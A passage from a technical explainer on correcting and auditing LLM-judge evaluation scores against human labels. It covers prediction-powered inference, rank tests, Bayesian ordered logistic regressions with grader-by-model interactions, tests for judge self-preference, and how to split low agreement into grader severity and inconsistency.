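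*Efficient Inference* compared these versions in a simulation where the judge gave scores of 1, 2 or 3, and raised the average true quality at a score of 3 from 3 to 9. Coverage was close to 90% for every corrected method. When the three averages lay on a straight line, the intervals were equally wide. As the averages moved further from a straight line, the original PPI had the widest intervals, PPI++ had slightly narrower ones, and the flexible version had the narrowest.

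### Rank tests

Many researchers analyse ordinal scores with rank tests, which use only the order of the scores. PPI does not apply directly to these tests because it corrects averages of values computed separately for each item, and the rank of one response depends on every other response in the sample.

Arawjo solves this by restating what each test measures as a quantity that doesn't depend on sample size. For example, the Mann-Whitney test, which compares two independent groups, is restated as the probability that a random response from one model scores higher than a random response from the other. An analyst can estimate this probability from the judge's scores, use the labelled subset to measure how much the result differs between judge and human scores, and correct for the difference. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for paired scores, and the Kruskal-Wallis test, for three or more groups,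 need similar restatements. The Friedman test ranks several models' responses separately within each task, so PPI can average its ranks directly.

The evalstats package, which kept false positives at about 5% in simulations, contains these four tests and five corrected versions of t-tests and analyses of variance. Arawjo also tested the whole package by letting it select every method automatically in 717,600 simulated analyses, with two to ten conditions and 15 to 1,000 items. False positives and coverage stayed close to their targets. With three conditions, the corrected tests were on average about nine percentage points more likely to detect a real difference than tests on the human labels alone. For pass/fail data, Arawjo validated only two of the t-tests, so the rank tests are for scores with more than two levels.

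PPI's usual intervals also assume that averages are roughly normally distributed. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) avoids this assumption by bootstrapping both the labelled and the unlabelled responses. The resulting intervals were about as wide as PPI's. However, resampling doesn't solve the problem of a small labelled subset. In Arawjo's simulations, ordinary bootstrap intervals were too narrow in most settings with fewer than 100 items.

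### Rankings

To compare models on a leaderboard, a team can correct each model's score and then test which pairs differ by more than chance would explain. Ten models make 45 pairs, and some will appear to differ by luck. The evalstats package widens the intervals to account for the number of comparisons and puts models whose scores are not clearly different in the same band.

A search engine's output is also a ranking. People and judges assess one document at a time, but a common measure, Precision@K, is calculated for each query as the share of the top K results that are relevant. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) has the judge give each document a probability of being relevant, uses these probabilities to calculate the expected Precision@K for each query, and applies PPI++ at the query level.

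On a public set of shopping searches, Divekar combined 30 human-labelled queries with 60,000 graded by Claude 3 Sonnet. The standard error of Precision@4 fell from 4.45 to 3.50. Using only 3,000 judged queries gave almost the same result, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty already came from the 30 human-labelled ones. Claude 3 Haiku, which cost about a twelfth as much, gave a standard error of 3.86.

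Divekar also ranked three versions of a working search system with 100 human labels and 8,400 judge scores. The uncorrected scores were too high for all three versions and could not separate them. A live test with customers confirmed the ranking from the corrected scores, and the top version raised daily sales by about 4%. This evidence is encouraging but thin, since a random guess would rank three systems correctly one time in six.

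### Very few labels

PPI++ is guaranteed to be at least as precise as human labels alone only when samples are large. With a small labelled subset, its estimated weight on the judge scores can be far from the best one.

Eyre and Madras studied this with more than 50,000 responses from several language models, which people had marked as refusals or not. In each of 350 draws, they took a small labelled set and 1,000 other responses and estimated the refusal rate. Across all the data, PPI++ had a lower average error than human labels alone. For individual models, its average error ranged from about 30% lower to 20% higher.

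They trace the failures to the denominator of the weight, which is the variance of the automatic scores. When that variance is small, a slight error in the estimated covariance produces a large error in the weight. Suppose a judge flags only 3% of responses as refusals. In more than half of random samples of 20 responses, it would flag none, so the team would have no basis for choosing a weight.

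Their remedy is ridge regression, which adds a positive number to the denominator and so pulls the weight towards zero. On the data where PPI++ had done 20% worse than human labels alone, the ridge version did about 10% better. The evalstats package stabilises the weight in its own way and outputs no corrected results with fewer than 15 labels.

### Apparent perfect agreement

If the judge matched humans on all 30 labelled responses, every difference would be zero, and so would the correction and its estimated variance. PPI would then return the raw judge score with an interval that makes no allowance for judge error.

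A judge that disagrees with humans on 5% of responses has a 21% chance of matching the human labels on all 30 human-labeled responses. If every disagreement is a response that the judge passes and humans fail, its pass rate is five points too high. With 1,000 judge scores, the standard error would be at most 1.6 points, so a confidence interval computed from them would usually miss the true pass rate.

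Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled responses for each model, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails. The two errors cancel in the average difference but restore some uncertainty. With 30 real labels, the correction's standard error rises from zero to about 4.4 points. At the time of Arawjo's paper, evalstats did not make this adjustment automatically, so analysts had to add the two responses themselves and report doing so.

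### A changed share of good responses

PPI assumes that the average human-minus-judge difference is the same on the labelled responses as on the rest. Lee and colleagues show that this assumption fails when the share of good responses differs between the two sets, even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

The size of the bias follows from the shrinkage rule. If the true pass rate was θ₁ on the labelled responses and is θ₂ on the new ones, then

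bias of PPI = (1 − J) × (θ₁ − θ₂)

bias of PPI++ = (1 − λJ) × (θ₁ − θ₂).

If the team corrected B's scores with labels from A, PPI would give 38% instead of 30%, as in the earlier example. PPI++, with the best weight for A's data (0.52), would give 44%. PPI++ does worse here because it relies more on the old human pass rate, but that same reliance makes it more precise when the labels are a random sample. Rogan-Gladen would give 30%, and it is the better choice when a team has to reuse old labels and has good reason to think the judge's error rates have not changed. With new random labels, PPI++ is more precise than Rogan-Gladen and assumes less.

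### Labels that are not a random sample

People often label whatever is quickest to read. Suppose the judge's specificity on B's responses is 0.90 for short ones and 0.50 for long ones, half the responses are of each kind, and humans pass 30% of both. If the team labels only short responses, it will find that the judge overstates the pass rate by four points, but the overstatement across all responses is 18 points. PPI would then estimate a pass rate of 44%, and PPI++ about 39%. The human labels alone would have given the correct 30%, so adding the judge made the estimate worse.

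A simple check compares the judge's pass rate on the labelled subset with its rate on the other responses. In this case the rates would be 34% and 48%. With 200 and 1,000 responses, random sampling produces a gap of more than about 7.6 points only one time in 20. The check also detects the reuse of A's labels for B, where the judge's rates are 60% and 48%. But it can't prove that a sample is random, because the judge can have the same pass rate on two sets of responses and make different errors on them.

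In Arawjo's simulations, the corrected tests did worse when labelling was not random, though tests on paired data withstood mild departures best. A team can, however, deliberately label some kinds of response more often than others if it records the probability of labelling each one. Design-based supervised learning, a method from the social sciences, uses these probabilities to give every labelled response a corrected score:

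corrected score = judge's score + (human label − judge's score) / probability of labelling

Unlabelled responses keep the judge's score. In the running example, the team labels 200 of B's 1,200 responses, so each response has a 1/6 probability of being labelled and each human correction counts six times. A response that the judge passes and a human fails gets 1 − 6 = −5. This score is not meaningful as a grade, but it accounts for similar errors in the responses that nobody checked. The judge passes 576 of the 1,200 responses. The labelled subset typically contains 42 wrong passes and six wrong fails, so the corrected total is 576 − 252 + 36 = 360, or 30%.

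Design-based supervised learning gives nearly the same estimate as PPI when every response is equally likely to be labeled. A team could also label a third of the long responses and a twelfth of the short ones without introducing bias, as long as every response had some chance of being labeled. An analyst can use the corrected scores as the outcome in an ordinary regression. Arawjo chose PPI for evalstats because it extends more easily to familiar significance tests, and because design-based supervised learning has performed inconsistently for reasons researchers do not yet understand.

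## How can one regression compare models and audit the grader at the same time?

PPI removes the judge's average error from a result without describing that error. A team may also want to know how strict the judge is, or whether it grades two models differently. Dubois and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, address these questions and compare the models in a single regression. It predicts each grade, whether from a person or a judge, using who gave it and which model wrote the response. They demonstrate the method only on simulated data, so their examples show how to set up and read such a regression but not how well it works on real grades.

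### Log-odds and the link function

A linear regression predicts an outcome with a weighted sum, such as an average plus an amount for the grader plus an amount for the model. With pass/fail grades, this sum could predict a pass rate above 100% or below zero. A generalised linear model (GLM) avoids the problem with a link function, which converts the pass rate to a scale without limits. The usual choice for pass/fail data is the log-odds:

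log-odds = ln[pass rate / (1 − pass rate)]

A pass rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 30% has log-odds of −0.85. Equal steps on the log-odds scale multiply the odds by the same factor. *Propensity Inference* (2026), which uses such regressions to study what influences models' behaviour, gives the examples of increases from 1% to 2%, 5% to 10%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98%. Each increase roughly doubles the odds, which adds about 0.7 to the log-odds.

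For the running example, the simplest regression with a grader term and a model term is

log-odds of a pass = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model.

Dubois and colleagues code the grader as +1 for the judge and −1 for the human, and the model as +1 for A and −1 for B. β₀ is then the average over the graders and models. Going from the human to the judge raises the grader variable by 2, so the judge-minus-human difference is 2β₁. The A-minus-B difference is likewise 2β₂, so reporting β₂ as the gap between the models would halve it.

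### The ordered logistic model

Scores from 1 to 10 need a different outcome model in the regression. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) warn in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that treating them as evenly spaced numbers can distort the estimated effects, and that more data will not fix the distortion.

The ordered logistic model places the responses on a continuous scale that nobody observes directly, called the latent scale. Cutpoints divide this scale into the possible scores. The regression's weighted sum, φ, gives the centre of a response's position on the scale, and random variation around φ determines which score the response receives. The probability of a score of j or lower is

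P(score ≤ j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − φ)),

where c is the cutpoint just above score j. A higher φ makes low scores less likely and high scores more likely.

In one of Dubois and colleagues' simulated fits, the cutpoint between 4 and 5 is −0.20 and the one between 5 and 6 is 1.29. With φ = 0, the probability of a score of 4 or lower is 0.45, and the probability of 5 or lower is 0.78. The difference, 0.33, is the probability of exactly 5. The analyst does not have to choose the cutpoints, because the regression estimates them from the scores. (Their text describes a scale from 1 to 10 but lists ten cutpoints, enough for eleven scores. The accompanying software example uses 0 to 10.)

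When neighbouring cutpoints are far apart, a response has to improve a lot to gain one point. In the same fit, the latent distance between neighbouring cutpoints ranges from 0.62 at the top of the scale to 1.82 in the band for a score of 6. The latent units have no fixed meaning, so an effect of 1 in one study may not equal an effect of 1 in another. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) shows for a related model that shifting and stretching the whole latent scale leaves every predicted score unchanged if the other parameters change to match.

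### Priors, posteriors and software

Dubois and colleagues fit their regressions with Bayesian methods. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives each coefficient a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value seems. The analyst then uses the data to update the prior, and the updated distribution is called the posterior. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability.

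Their prior for the intercept and for each grader and model effect is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For pass/fail data, this prior on the intercept puts 95% of the probability on pass rates between about 12% and 88%. With 200 labels, it has little influence unless the true rate is extreme. It is a poor choice for a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 responses, which has log-odds of −6.9. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends prior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates grades from the priors alone to see whether they look reasonable.

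The institute's open-source software for these regressions is also called HiBayES. It reads logs from Inspect (the institute's evaluation framework), prepares the data, fits and checks one or more regressions, and produces plots and tables. It draws thousands of samples from the posterior in several separate runs, called chains. One check, R-hat, compares the chains and should be close to 1. If it is well above 1, the chains have not settled on the same distribution, and the analyst shouldn't interpret the results. The package is still in development, and users should expect bugs, according to its *Getting Started* page.

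### The simulated example

Dubois and colleagues imagine a researcher choosing between two models, A and B. Each model answers the same 50 open-ended questions, and both the researcher and a judge score all 100 responses. The researcher fits an ordered logistic regression with a grader term and a model term to the 200 scores. The judge-minus-human effect is negative and the A-minus-B effect is positive, and both credible intervals exclude zero. The researcher concludes that the judge is stricter than the human grader and that A is better than B.

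Researchers decide whether the grader term belongs in the regression by comparing versions with and without it using leave-one-out cross-validation. For each grade, this method fits the regression to all the others and takes the log of the probability that regression gives the omitted grade, then sums these logs. A common shortcut, the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), estimates the same total without refitting. An unnecessary term tends to lower the total because it fits chance patterns in the other grades. Better prediction alone does not show that an effect is large, so Dubois and colleagues also tell researchers to examine the coefficient and its interval.

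The latent effect has to be converted into scores. The average score a regression predicts is the sum of the probabilities of scoring above each cutpoint. With the ten fitted cutpoints, a human at φ = 0.5 would give an average score of 4.84 and a judge at φ = −0.5 would give 4.07, so a latent difference of 1 corresponds to about 0.8 points in the middle of the scale. Between φ = 2.5 and φ = 3.5, where the cutpoints are further apart, the same difference corresponds to about 0.7 points.

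### When is a difference small enough to ignore?

A credible interval that includes zero doesn't show that two graders or models are equivalent, because the study may have had too little data. Dubois and colleagues suggest defining a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences that the researcher considers too small to matter, and mention −0.18 to 0.18 on the log-odds scale as a common default. If the whole credible interval lies within the region, the researcher can treat the difference as negligible.

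That default is wide for many AI evaluations. Near a pass rate of 50%, a difference of 0.18 is 4.5 percentage points, as large as the false lead that an excellent judge gave model D over model C. Dubois and colleagues compare the region with the grader coefficient, which is only half the difference under plus-or-minus-one coding. A coefficient of 0.18 could then mean pass rates of 45.5% and 54.5%, a gap of nine points. It is safer to choose the region in percentage points or score points and compare it with the full difference.

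Demonstrating equivalence takes a lot of data. For two models that both pass half their tasks, fitting the interval for the difference inside ±0.18 would take about 950 human labels per model, even if the estimate were exactly zero. With 200 per model, the interval would be about ±0.39.

Luettgau and colleagues use a weaker rule, under which two models perform equivalently if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. If one model passed five of ten tasks and another passed 100 of 200, the first model's interval would run from roughly 23% to 77% and contain the second's. The two would count as equivalent, although the first model's true pass rate could easily be 30% or 70%.

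### Does one fit answer both questions?

The researcher's regression has one coefficient for the gap between the models, so it assumes that humans and the judge see the same gap on the latent scale. The running example violates this assumption, even though the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models:

| Log-odds of a pass | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
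| Humans | 0.00 | −0.85 | 0.85 |
| Judge | 0.41 | −0.08 | 0.49 |
| Judge minus humans | 0.41 | 0.77 | −0.36 |

A regression without an interaction blends the humans' 0.85 with the judge's 0.49, giving more weight to whichever grader supplies more data. With 200 human labels and 1,200 judge scores per model, the estimate centres on 0.53. In human pass rates, that is 46% for A and 34% for B, a gap of 12.7 points instead of 20. The standard error is only about two points, so a typical 95% interval would exclude the true gap. More judge scores would move the estimate still closer to 0.49. If humans and the judge graded the same number of responses, as in the simulated example, the estimate would be about 0.66, or a gap of 16 points.

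Adding an interaction solves this problem:

log-odds of a pass = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model + β₃ × grader × model

For the running example, the coefficients centre on −0.130, 0.293, 0.333 and −0.090. The gap is 2(β₂ − β₃) = 0.85 for humans and 2(β₂ + β₃) = 0.49 for the judge. The team has to calculate the gap for humans, because 2β₂ = 0.67 is the average of the two gaps even when the regression includes the interaction. The simplest way is to have the regression predict each model's pass rate with the grader set to "human", then subtract. This gives 50% − 30% = 20 points and avoids mistakes with the coding.

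Dubois and colleagues include grader-by-model terms when they test whether judges favour their own model family. They give every combination of grader and model its own coefficient, in addition to the grader and model effects, so no single coefficient is the human-level gap. Predictions from the whole regression still give that gap. Adding the interaction takes one extra line of configuration in the software.

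### Why model selection can drop the interaction

Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to prefer the simpler regression when two versions predict about equally well, unless theory justifies the added complexity. In the running example, following that advice could easily lead researchers to drop the interaction and estimate the wrong gap between the models. The interaction has an expected size of −0.36 on the log-odds scale, but its standard error is about 0.23 because there are only 200 human labels per model, so typical data would give a p-value of about 0.11.

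Cross-validation would be just as inconclusive. Adding the interaction improves the fit by about 1.3 units of log-probability, and subtracting about 1 for the extra coefficient leaves a gain of 0.3. A team that treated this as a tie and chose the simpler model, without the interaction, would report 12.7 points.

The team should keep the interaction between grader and model even if it doesn't improve the predictions, because the shrinkage rule implies that an imperfect judge will usually report a different gap between the models than humans do. An equivalence test on the grader effect alone can miss this difference, because a judge can have the same average pass rate as humans over both models while overrating one and underrating the other.

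### An interaction is not proof of unequal error rates

In the table above, the judge adds 0.41 to A's log-odds and 0.77 to B's, even though its error rates are identical for both models. B benefits more only because more of its responses are bad, not because the judge favours it.

To test for differential error, the team can make the judge's verdict the outcome and the human label a predictor:

log-odds that the judge passes = b₀ + b₁ × human label + b₂ × model + b₃ × human label × model

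In the running example, the log-odds are 2.20 for responses that humans pass (a sensitivity of 0.90) and −0.85 for responses that humans fail (a false-pass rate of 0.30). These values are the same for A and B, so b₂ and b₃ are both zero. If either were nonzero, it would mean that the judge's sensitivity or specificity differs between the models. *Play Favorites* similarly uses the human score as a predictor to separate a judge's preference for its own model from real differences in quality.

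The first regression shows whether the gap differs between humans and the judge, and the second shows whether the judge makes errors at different rates. A team that wants to estimate the human gap and audit the judge for differential error needs both, either as separate regressions or as linked parts of a larger one.

### Two grades of the same response

None of the regressions in *Skewed Score* has a term for the individual response, so they treat the human's and the judge's grades of one response as independent once the grader, the model and any other included factors are known. But if a response is unusually good, both graders are more likely to pass it. In the running example, the correlation between their verdicts is 0.61 for A's responses and 0.55 for B's.

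Ignoring this correlation makes some intervals too narrow and others too wide. Suppose a human and the judge both grade 200 responses from each of two models. If the 800 grades were independent, the gap between the models (averaged over the graders) and the difference between the graders (averaged over the models) would each have a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. The true standard error of the model gap is 4.3 points, because a second grade of the same response adds less information than a grade of a new response. The true standard error of the grader difference is 2.2 points, because the quality of the response affects both grades and largely cancels when the team subtracts one from the other.

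The usual remedy is a response-level effect, u, which is the same for every grade of one response:

log-odds of a pass = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model + β₃ × grader × model + u

The regression assumes that the values of u follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and estimates how widely they vary. *LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of AI tutors, also used hierarchical regressions because its experts and role-playing learners each assessed every system several times, and treating their ratings as independent would have made the estimates look too certain. In the simulated example above, the two models answer the same questions, so a second shared effect for the question would be appropriate.

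Adding a response effect changes the coefficients so that they compare the models on responses with the same u. On the log-odds scale, this gap is larger than the gap in overall pass rates. To reproduce the agreement in the running example, u would need a standard deviation of about 4, and the human gap between A and B would rise from 0.85 to about 2.2. The pass rates are still 50% and 30%, but to recover them the team has to average the regression's predictions over the whole distribution of u, not just predict at u = 0.

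HiBayES's built-in regressions for grader effects don't include a response effect. According to its *Statistical Models* page, the binomial regression is non-hierarchical and the ordered logistic model supports main effects and interactions, but users can add other structures as custom models.

### How the judge's scores add precision

The interaction alone removes the bias but adds no precision. It gives the regression four coefficients for four pass rates, so the human-level gap depends only on the human labels. The gap's standard error is 4.8 points however many responses the judge grades.

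A prior can change this, though not safely. The priors in *Skewed Score* give the difference between the human and judge gaps a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, so the estimate for the running example would move only from 0.85 to 0.84. If the team instead used a standard deviation of 0.2, assuming that the gaps probably differ by no more than a few tenths, the judge's scores would lower the estimate of the human gap to about 0.67. The interval would be narrower, but only because the team had assumed that the judge's gap was nearly right.

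The response effect makes better use of the judge's scores. The regression estimates how closely the judge's verdicts follow the humans' from the responses with two grades, then adjusts the human-level estimate much as PPI++ does. If the team lets the spread of u differ between the models, the regression has six parameters for the six free proportions in the two labelled tables, and in large samples it is exactly as precise as PPI++.

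A regression can be more precise still if the team is willing to assume more. The team could estimate a human pass rate for each model and one sensitivity and specificity for both, fitting all four numbers to the human labels and judge scores together. For responses without a human label, the regression would average over the two labels that a person might have given. The table compares the results for the running example, in percentage points:

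| Analysis | Gap centres on | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 20 | 4.8 |
| Regression without interaction | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| Regression with interaction | 20 | 4.8 |
| Interaction and response effect | 20 | 4.1 |
| Joint regression, same error rates for both models | 20 | 3.0 |
| PPI++ | 20 | 4.1 |

The last regression would need less than half as many responses as an analysis of the human labels alone to reach the same precision, because labels from each model help estimate the judge's error rates on both. That advantage disappears if the error rates differ between the models. C and D are equally good, but the judge's specificity is 0.97 on C and 0.88 on D, so the same regression would average the two and put D about four points ahead.

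### Regression or PPI?

The main advantage of a regression is that it describes the judge's errors. It can estimate how much stricter the judge is than people, whether that difference depends on the model being graded, and how uncertain each of these estimates is. It can also pool information across models or graders, which helps when each has few labels. PPI has a narrower purpose, which is to correct the result without explaining the cause of the error.

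A regression can mislead if its assumed form is wrong. With pass/fail grades and two models, this risk is small because the regression can have a separate parameter for every proportion. With ten possible scores, 20 models and a response effect, the assumptions about normal distributions, shared cutpoints and absent interactions start to matter. For example, if humans and the judge share one set of cutpoints, the regression can represent a judge that is stricter by a constant amount on the latent scale, but not one that avoids extreme scores more than people do.

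PPI makes no such assumptions about the judge, but it requires that the responses people label be chosen at random or with known probabilities. If people labelled mostly short responses, a regression with the right length terms could adjust for that without known probabilities. If they labelled only short ones, the regression would have to extrapolate, and no human labels on long responses would be available to check the result.

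An analyst can test a regression's form by simulating new grades from it and comparing them with real ones. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) did this for judges whose earlier ratings influenced their later ones. After fitting a logistic regression to the ratings, it collected 3,000 fresh ratings per judge from 100 newly shuffled batches of the same 30 proposals. The effect of one rating on the next fell within the regression's narrow prediction intervals. Because the proposals were the same, this result is good evidence about the order effect but not about how the judges would rate new proposals.

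For the main comparison between models, PPI is the safer default when the labels are a random sample. Arawjo also chose a non-Bayesian approach for evalstats, while acknowledging that one of its recommended interval methods is an argument for Bayesian statistics. A team can combine regression and PPI by fitting a regression to predict human grades from judge scores and response features, then using those predictions in PPI in place of the raw scores. A poor regression would make the result less precise but would not bias it, provided the team fits the regression on separate labels.

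### Regressions on real grades

Several studies apply parts of this approach to real evaluations. Luettgau and colleagues fitted HiBayES regressions to benchmark results, including coding and reasoning tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They estimated that Claude answered 47% of the coding tasks and 84% of the reasoning tasks correctly, with an interval for each estimate. These regressions compare models and types of task but have no term for whether a human or a language-model judge graded the answers.

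*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used a logistic regression with a shared effect for each scientific paper to analyse experts' ratings of human and AI peer reviews. On all three measures, the regression results agreed in direction with a simpler analysis that compared reviews of the same paper. This agreement is reassuring about the regression's form, although in this study the AI systems wrote reviews and people did the grading.

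Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, come closer to a joint regression of human and judge grades. Their method, Bridge, gives each response a latent human score and assumes that

judge's latent score = β × human latent score + γ × response features.

The features might include length or formatting. Humans and the judge have separate cutpoints, so they can use the scale differently. The latent scores are unobserved, so the analyst first uses the judge's output probabilities or repeated gradings to estimate how likely it is to give each possible score. The analyst then converts these probabilities into a latent judge score and fits an ordered logistic regression that predicts the human labels from that score and the features.

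On real data from Chatbot Arena and BigGen Bench, a set of open-ended tasks, Bridge brought the predictions of six judges closer to human ratings than their raw scores were. It is less suited to removing all bias from a comparison of models, because its equation has no error term and so assumes that the listed features explain every systematic departure from the human score. If the judge favoured one model for a reason outside the list, the corrected scores could still favour that model.

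Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, show how to keep the human scale as the reference. They used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness on ten questions. A many-facet Rasch model, a relative of the ordered logistic model, gives each comment a latent score and each grader a severity level. For part of their analysis, they fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then measured how nine language models departed from that human scale.

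A scale fitted to the language models' ratings alone ranked the comments much as the human scale did (a Spearman correlation of 0.916), but it spaced the most severe questions, on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, further apart. The thresholds between answers were also out of order for some questions, including the one on violence, even though the language models agreed fairly well with one another on it (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758). An ordered logistic model would not have revealed this, because it forces its cutpoints into order. The study shows why a latent scale estimated only from language-model judges may not measure what humans mean by the same scores. It doesn't test a comparison of AI models, because people wrote the comments.

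Katoch and colleagues ranked AI models by fitting a joint regression to GPT-4's comparisons and scores on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. The regression included terms for response order, length and the judge's own model family. Correcting for these effects changed the ranking noticeably, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between the original and corrected versions. But they had no human labels to compare against, so they couldn't show that the corrected ranking is closer to human judgement. They also call the effect of response order significant, although its reported interval, −0.253 to 0.076, includes zero.

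## Which graders, items and response features cause the disagreement?

A joint regression with a grader term, a model term and their interaction can show that humans and a judge disagree about two models, but not why. A team can add more terms one at a time if it has several graders, several answers to each question or the length of each response. Dubois and colleagues give an equation for each extension and illustrate it with simulated data. In these equations, φ is again the regression's weighted sum.

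### Does a judge favour its own model family?

Suppose three graders score responses from models A and B: a human, judge A (from model A's family) and judge B (from model B's family). The regression becomes

φ = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂ × model + β₃(grader, model),

where β₁ has one value per grader and β₃ has one for each of the six combinations of grader and model. Every grader has to score both models, preferably on the same responses.

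The evidence that judge A favors model A is the judge's score gap between models A and B minus the human grader's gap. The judge's gap alone is not enough, because model A may be better. Comparing the two judges' scores for model A is not enough either, because judge A may be lenient with every model. In the simulated example, judge A's β₃ was higher for model A than for model B. Dubois and colleagues treat that difference as the key evidence of self-bias, although they want more data because the intervals overlapped. They did not subtract the human grader's difference, and model A was the better model overall.

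The β₃ terms can absorb part of the average gap between the models, even though β₂ also covers it. The regression has ten free coefficients for only six averages, so many sets of coefficients fit equally well. For example, a team could add 0.1 to β₂, subtract 0.1 from every β₃ for model A and add 0.1 to every β₃ for model B without changing any prediction. The priors then determine how much of the gap the regression assigns to β₃. With the priors in *Skewed Score* and plenty of data, if three graders' scores showed exactly the same gap, the regression would assign about a seventh of it to each grader's β₃ terms, so judge A would appear to favour model A. To avoid this, the team can force the β₃ terms to sum to zero across graders and across models, or compare predictions from the whole regression.

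Subtracting the human gap removes the difference in quality, but an imperfect judge also shrinks gaps. In the table, both judges have a sensitivity of 0.90 on both models. Judge B's specificity is also the same on both models, at 0.70. Judge A's is 0.70 on model B but 0.50 on model A, its relative.

| Grader | Passes, model A | Passes, model B | Gap | Gap minus human gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50% | 30% | 20 | |
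| Judge A | 70% | 48% | 22 | +2 |
| Judge B | 60% | 48% | 12 | −8 |

The last column correctly measures how far each judge distorts the comparison, but it measures favouritism poorly. Judge A's leniency towards the model from its own family adds ten points to the gap, but shrinkage cancels eight of them. Judge B treats the two models alike, yet the column makes it seem to favour its own family by eight points.

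Adding the human score as a predictor, as in the earlier test for differential error, separates favouritism from shrinkage. The regression in *Play Favorites* is

judge's score = baseline + β × human score + γ × (judge wrote the response) + λ × (same family wrote it)

The baseline depends on the judge, and another term adjusts for the aspect of quality being scored. The slope β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, and γ is the bonus it gives its own responses. In one of the paper's examples, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If this judge's own responses were half a point worse than its rivals' on the human scale, it would score them 0.15 points lower on average (0.8 × −0.5 + 0.25). Someone looking only at the judge's scores would conclude that it had no self-bias.

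This regression needs accurate human scores. If random error makes up 30% of the variance in human scores among each model's responses, the regression will underestimate the slope, and about 30% of any real difference in quality between models will end up in the bias terms. An unbiased judge from the better model's family would therefore seem to favour that model.

A family coefficient also doesn't explain why a judge favors responses from its own model family. One possible reason is that their wording is familiar. To test this, Awuni and colleagues record the probability each judge assigns to the text of each response, add it to the regression, and check how much the family coefficient changes.

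### Are judges as a group stricter than people?

With several human graders and several judges, a team could estimate a separate effect for each, but graders with few scores would get very uncertain estimates. A hierarchical regression instead treats each grader as a member of a group:

φ = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂ × model, where β₁(grader) ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

Human graders share one μ and σ, and judges share another. The difference between the two μs estimates how much stricter or more lenient judges are than people on average, while each σ measures how much graders of that kind differ from one another. Graders need to score the same responses, or random samples from the same pool. Otherwise, a person who happened to receive poor responses would look strict.

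The regression pulls each grader's estimate towards the group average, and it pulls hardest on graders with few scores. Statisticians call this partial pooling. For scores treated as ordinary numbers, the weight on a grader's own average is

weight = σ² / (σ² + s²/n),

where s is the standard deviation of single scores and n is the number of responses the grader scored. Suppose graders' severity has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and single scores have one of 2 points. If a grader's first ten scores average one point above the group's, the weight is 0.38, so the regression would estimate that the grader is about 0.4 points more lenient than the group. After 100 scores with the same average, the estimate would be about 0.9 points.

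Dubois and colleagues simulated three humans and three judges. The humans gave higher scores on average, and one judge was closer to them than the other two. These results are enough to choose among the three judges, but they are weak evidence about judges in general. If severity has a standard deviation (σ) of 0.5 points in both groups, the difference between two groups of three has a standard error of 0.41 points, however many responses they grade. Because the team also has to estimate σ from only six graders, the difference would have to be about 1.1 points for a 95% interval to exclude zero. Three graders also give a very imprecise estimate of σ, with a 95% interval from about half the observed standard deviation to more than six times that value, so the prior on σ can strongly affect the result.

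Judges may also not be fully independent of each other. Dubois and colleagues mention prompting one model in different ways to get more judges, but those judges would probably share many errors. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) compared five open-weight judges and found that, after adjusting for how each used the scale, judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family.

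### Do graders disagree more on some questions?

An item is a question or task in the evaluation. To find out whether disagreement is concentrated on certain items, the team adds two terms:

φ = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂ × model + β₃(item) + β₄(grader, item)

The item effect β₃ is high for questions that all graders score highly, usually because the questions are easy, so it does not measure disagreement. Disagreement on a particular question shows up in the grader-by-item term β₄, which is large when a grader is unusually strict or lenient on that question. If a judge is much harsher than people on a single question, it makes sense to check that question's marking guide, which may, for instance, omit an answer that people accept.

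Estimating β₄ requires several responses to each question. With only one response from each model, a large disagreement could come from the question or from an odd answer. If the difference between the judge's score and the human's had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across responses to the same question, the average difference on that question would have a standard error of about 1.1 points with two responses and 0.2 with 50. Having the judge grade the same two responses repeatedly would not help, because it would probably misread an odd answer the same way each time.

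Dubois and colleagues simulated four questions, with 25 answers per question from each of two models. One question received notably high scores and another low ones, but most of the grader-by-item terms were small and their intervals included zero. Real evaluations usually have hundreds of questions and a few answers to each. In that case, a team can make the item terms hierarchical too, so that a couple of odd answers do not make a question look like a major source of disagreement.

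### Is a low alpha due to severity or inconsistency?

Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic for any number of graders, is low both when graders use different standards and when they disagree about which responses are better. In the earlier example, a judge that scored every response two points too high had an alpha of 0.71. If it had instead given 4, 2, 8 and 6 to the responses that humans scored 2, 4, 6 and 8, alpha would have been similar, at 0.65. Subtracting each judge's average shift from its scores would raise the first alpha to 1, so the first judge only needs recalibrating. The second alpha would stay at 0.65 because that judge puts some responses in the wrong order.

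A fitted regression can make the same separation with many graders and questions:

1. Draw one set of coefficients from the posterior.
2. Use them to calculate each grader's probability of giving each score to each response, and draw a score at random from those probabilities.
3. Calculate alpha from the simulated scores.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The range that covers the middle 95% of the alphas is an interval for alpha.
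5. Run the simulation again, but subtract each grader's main effect from φ before drawing the scores.

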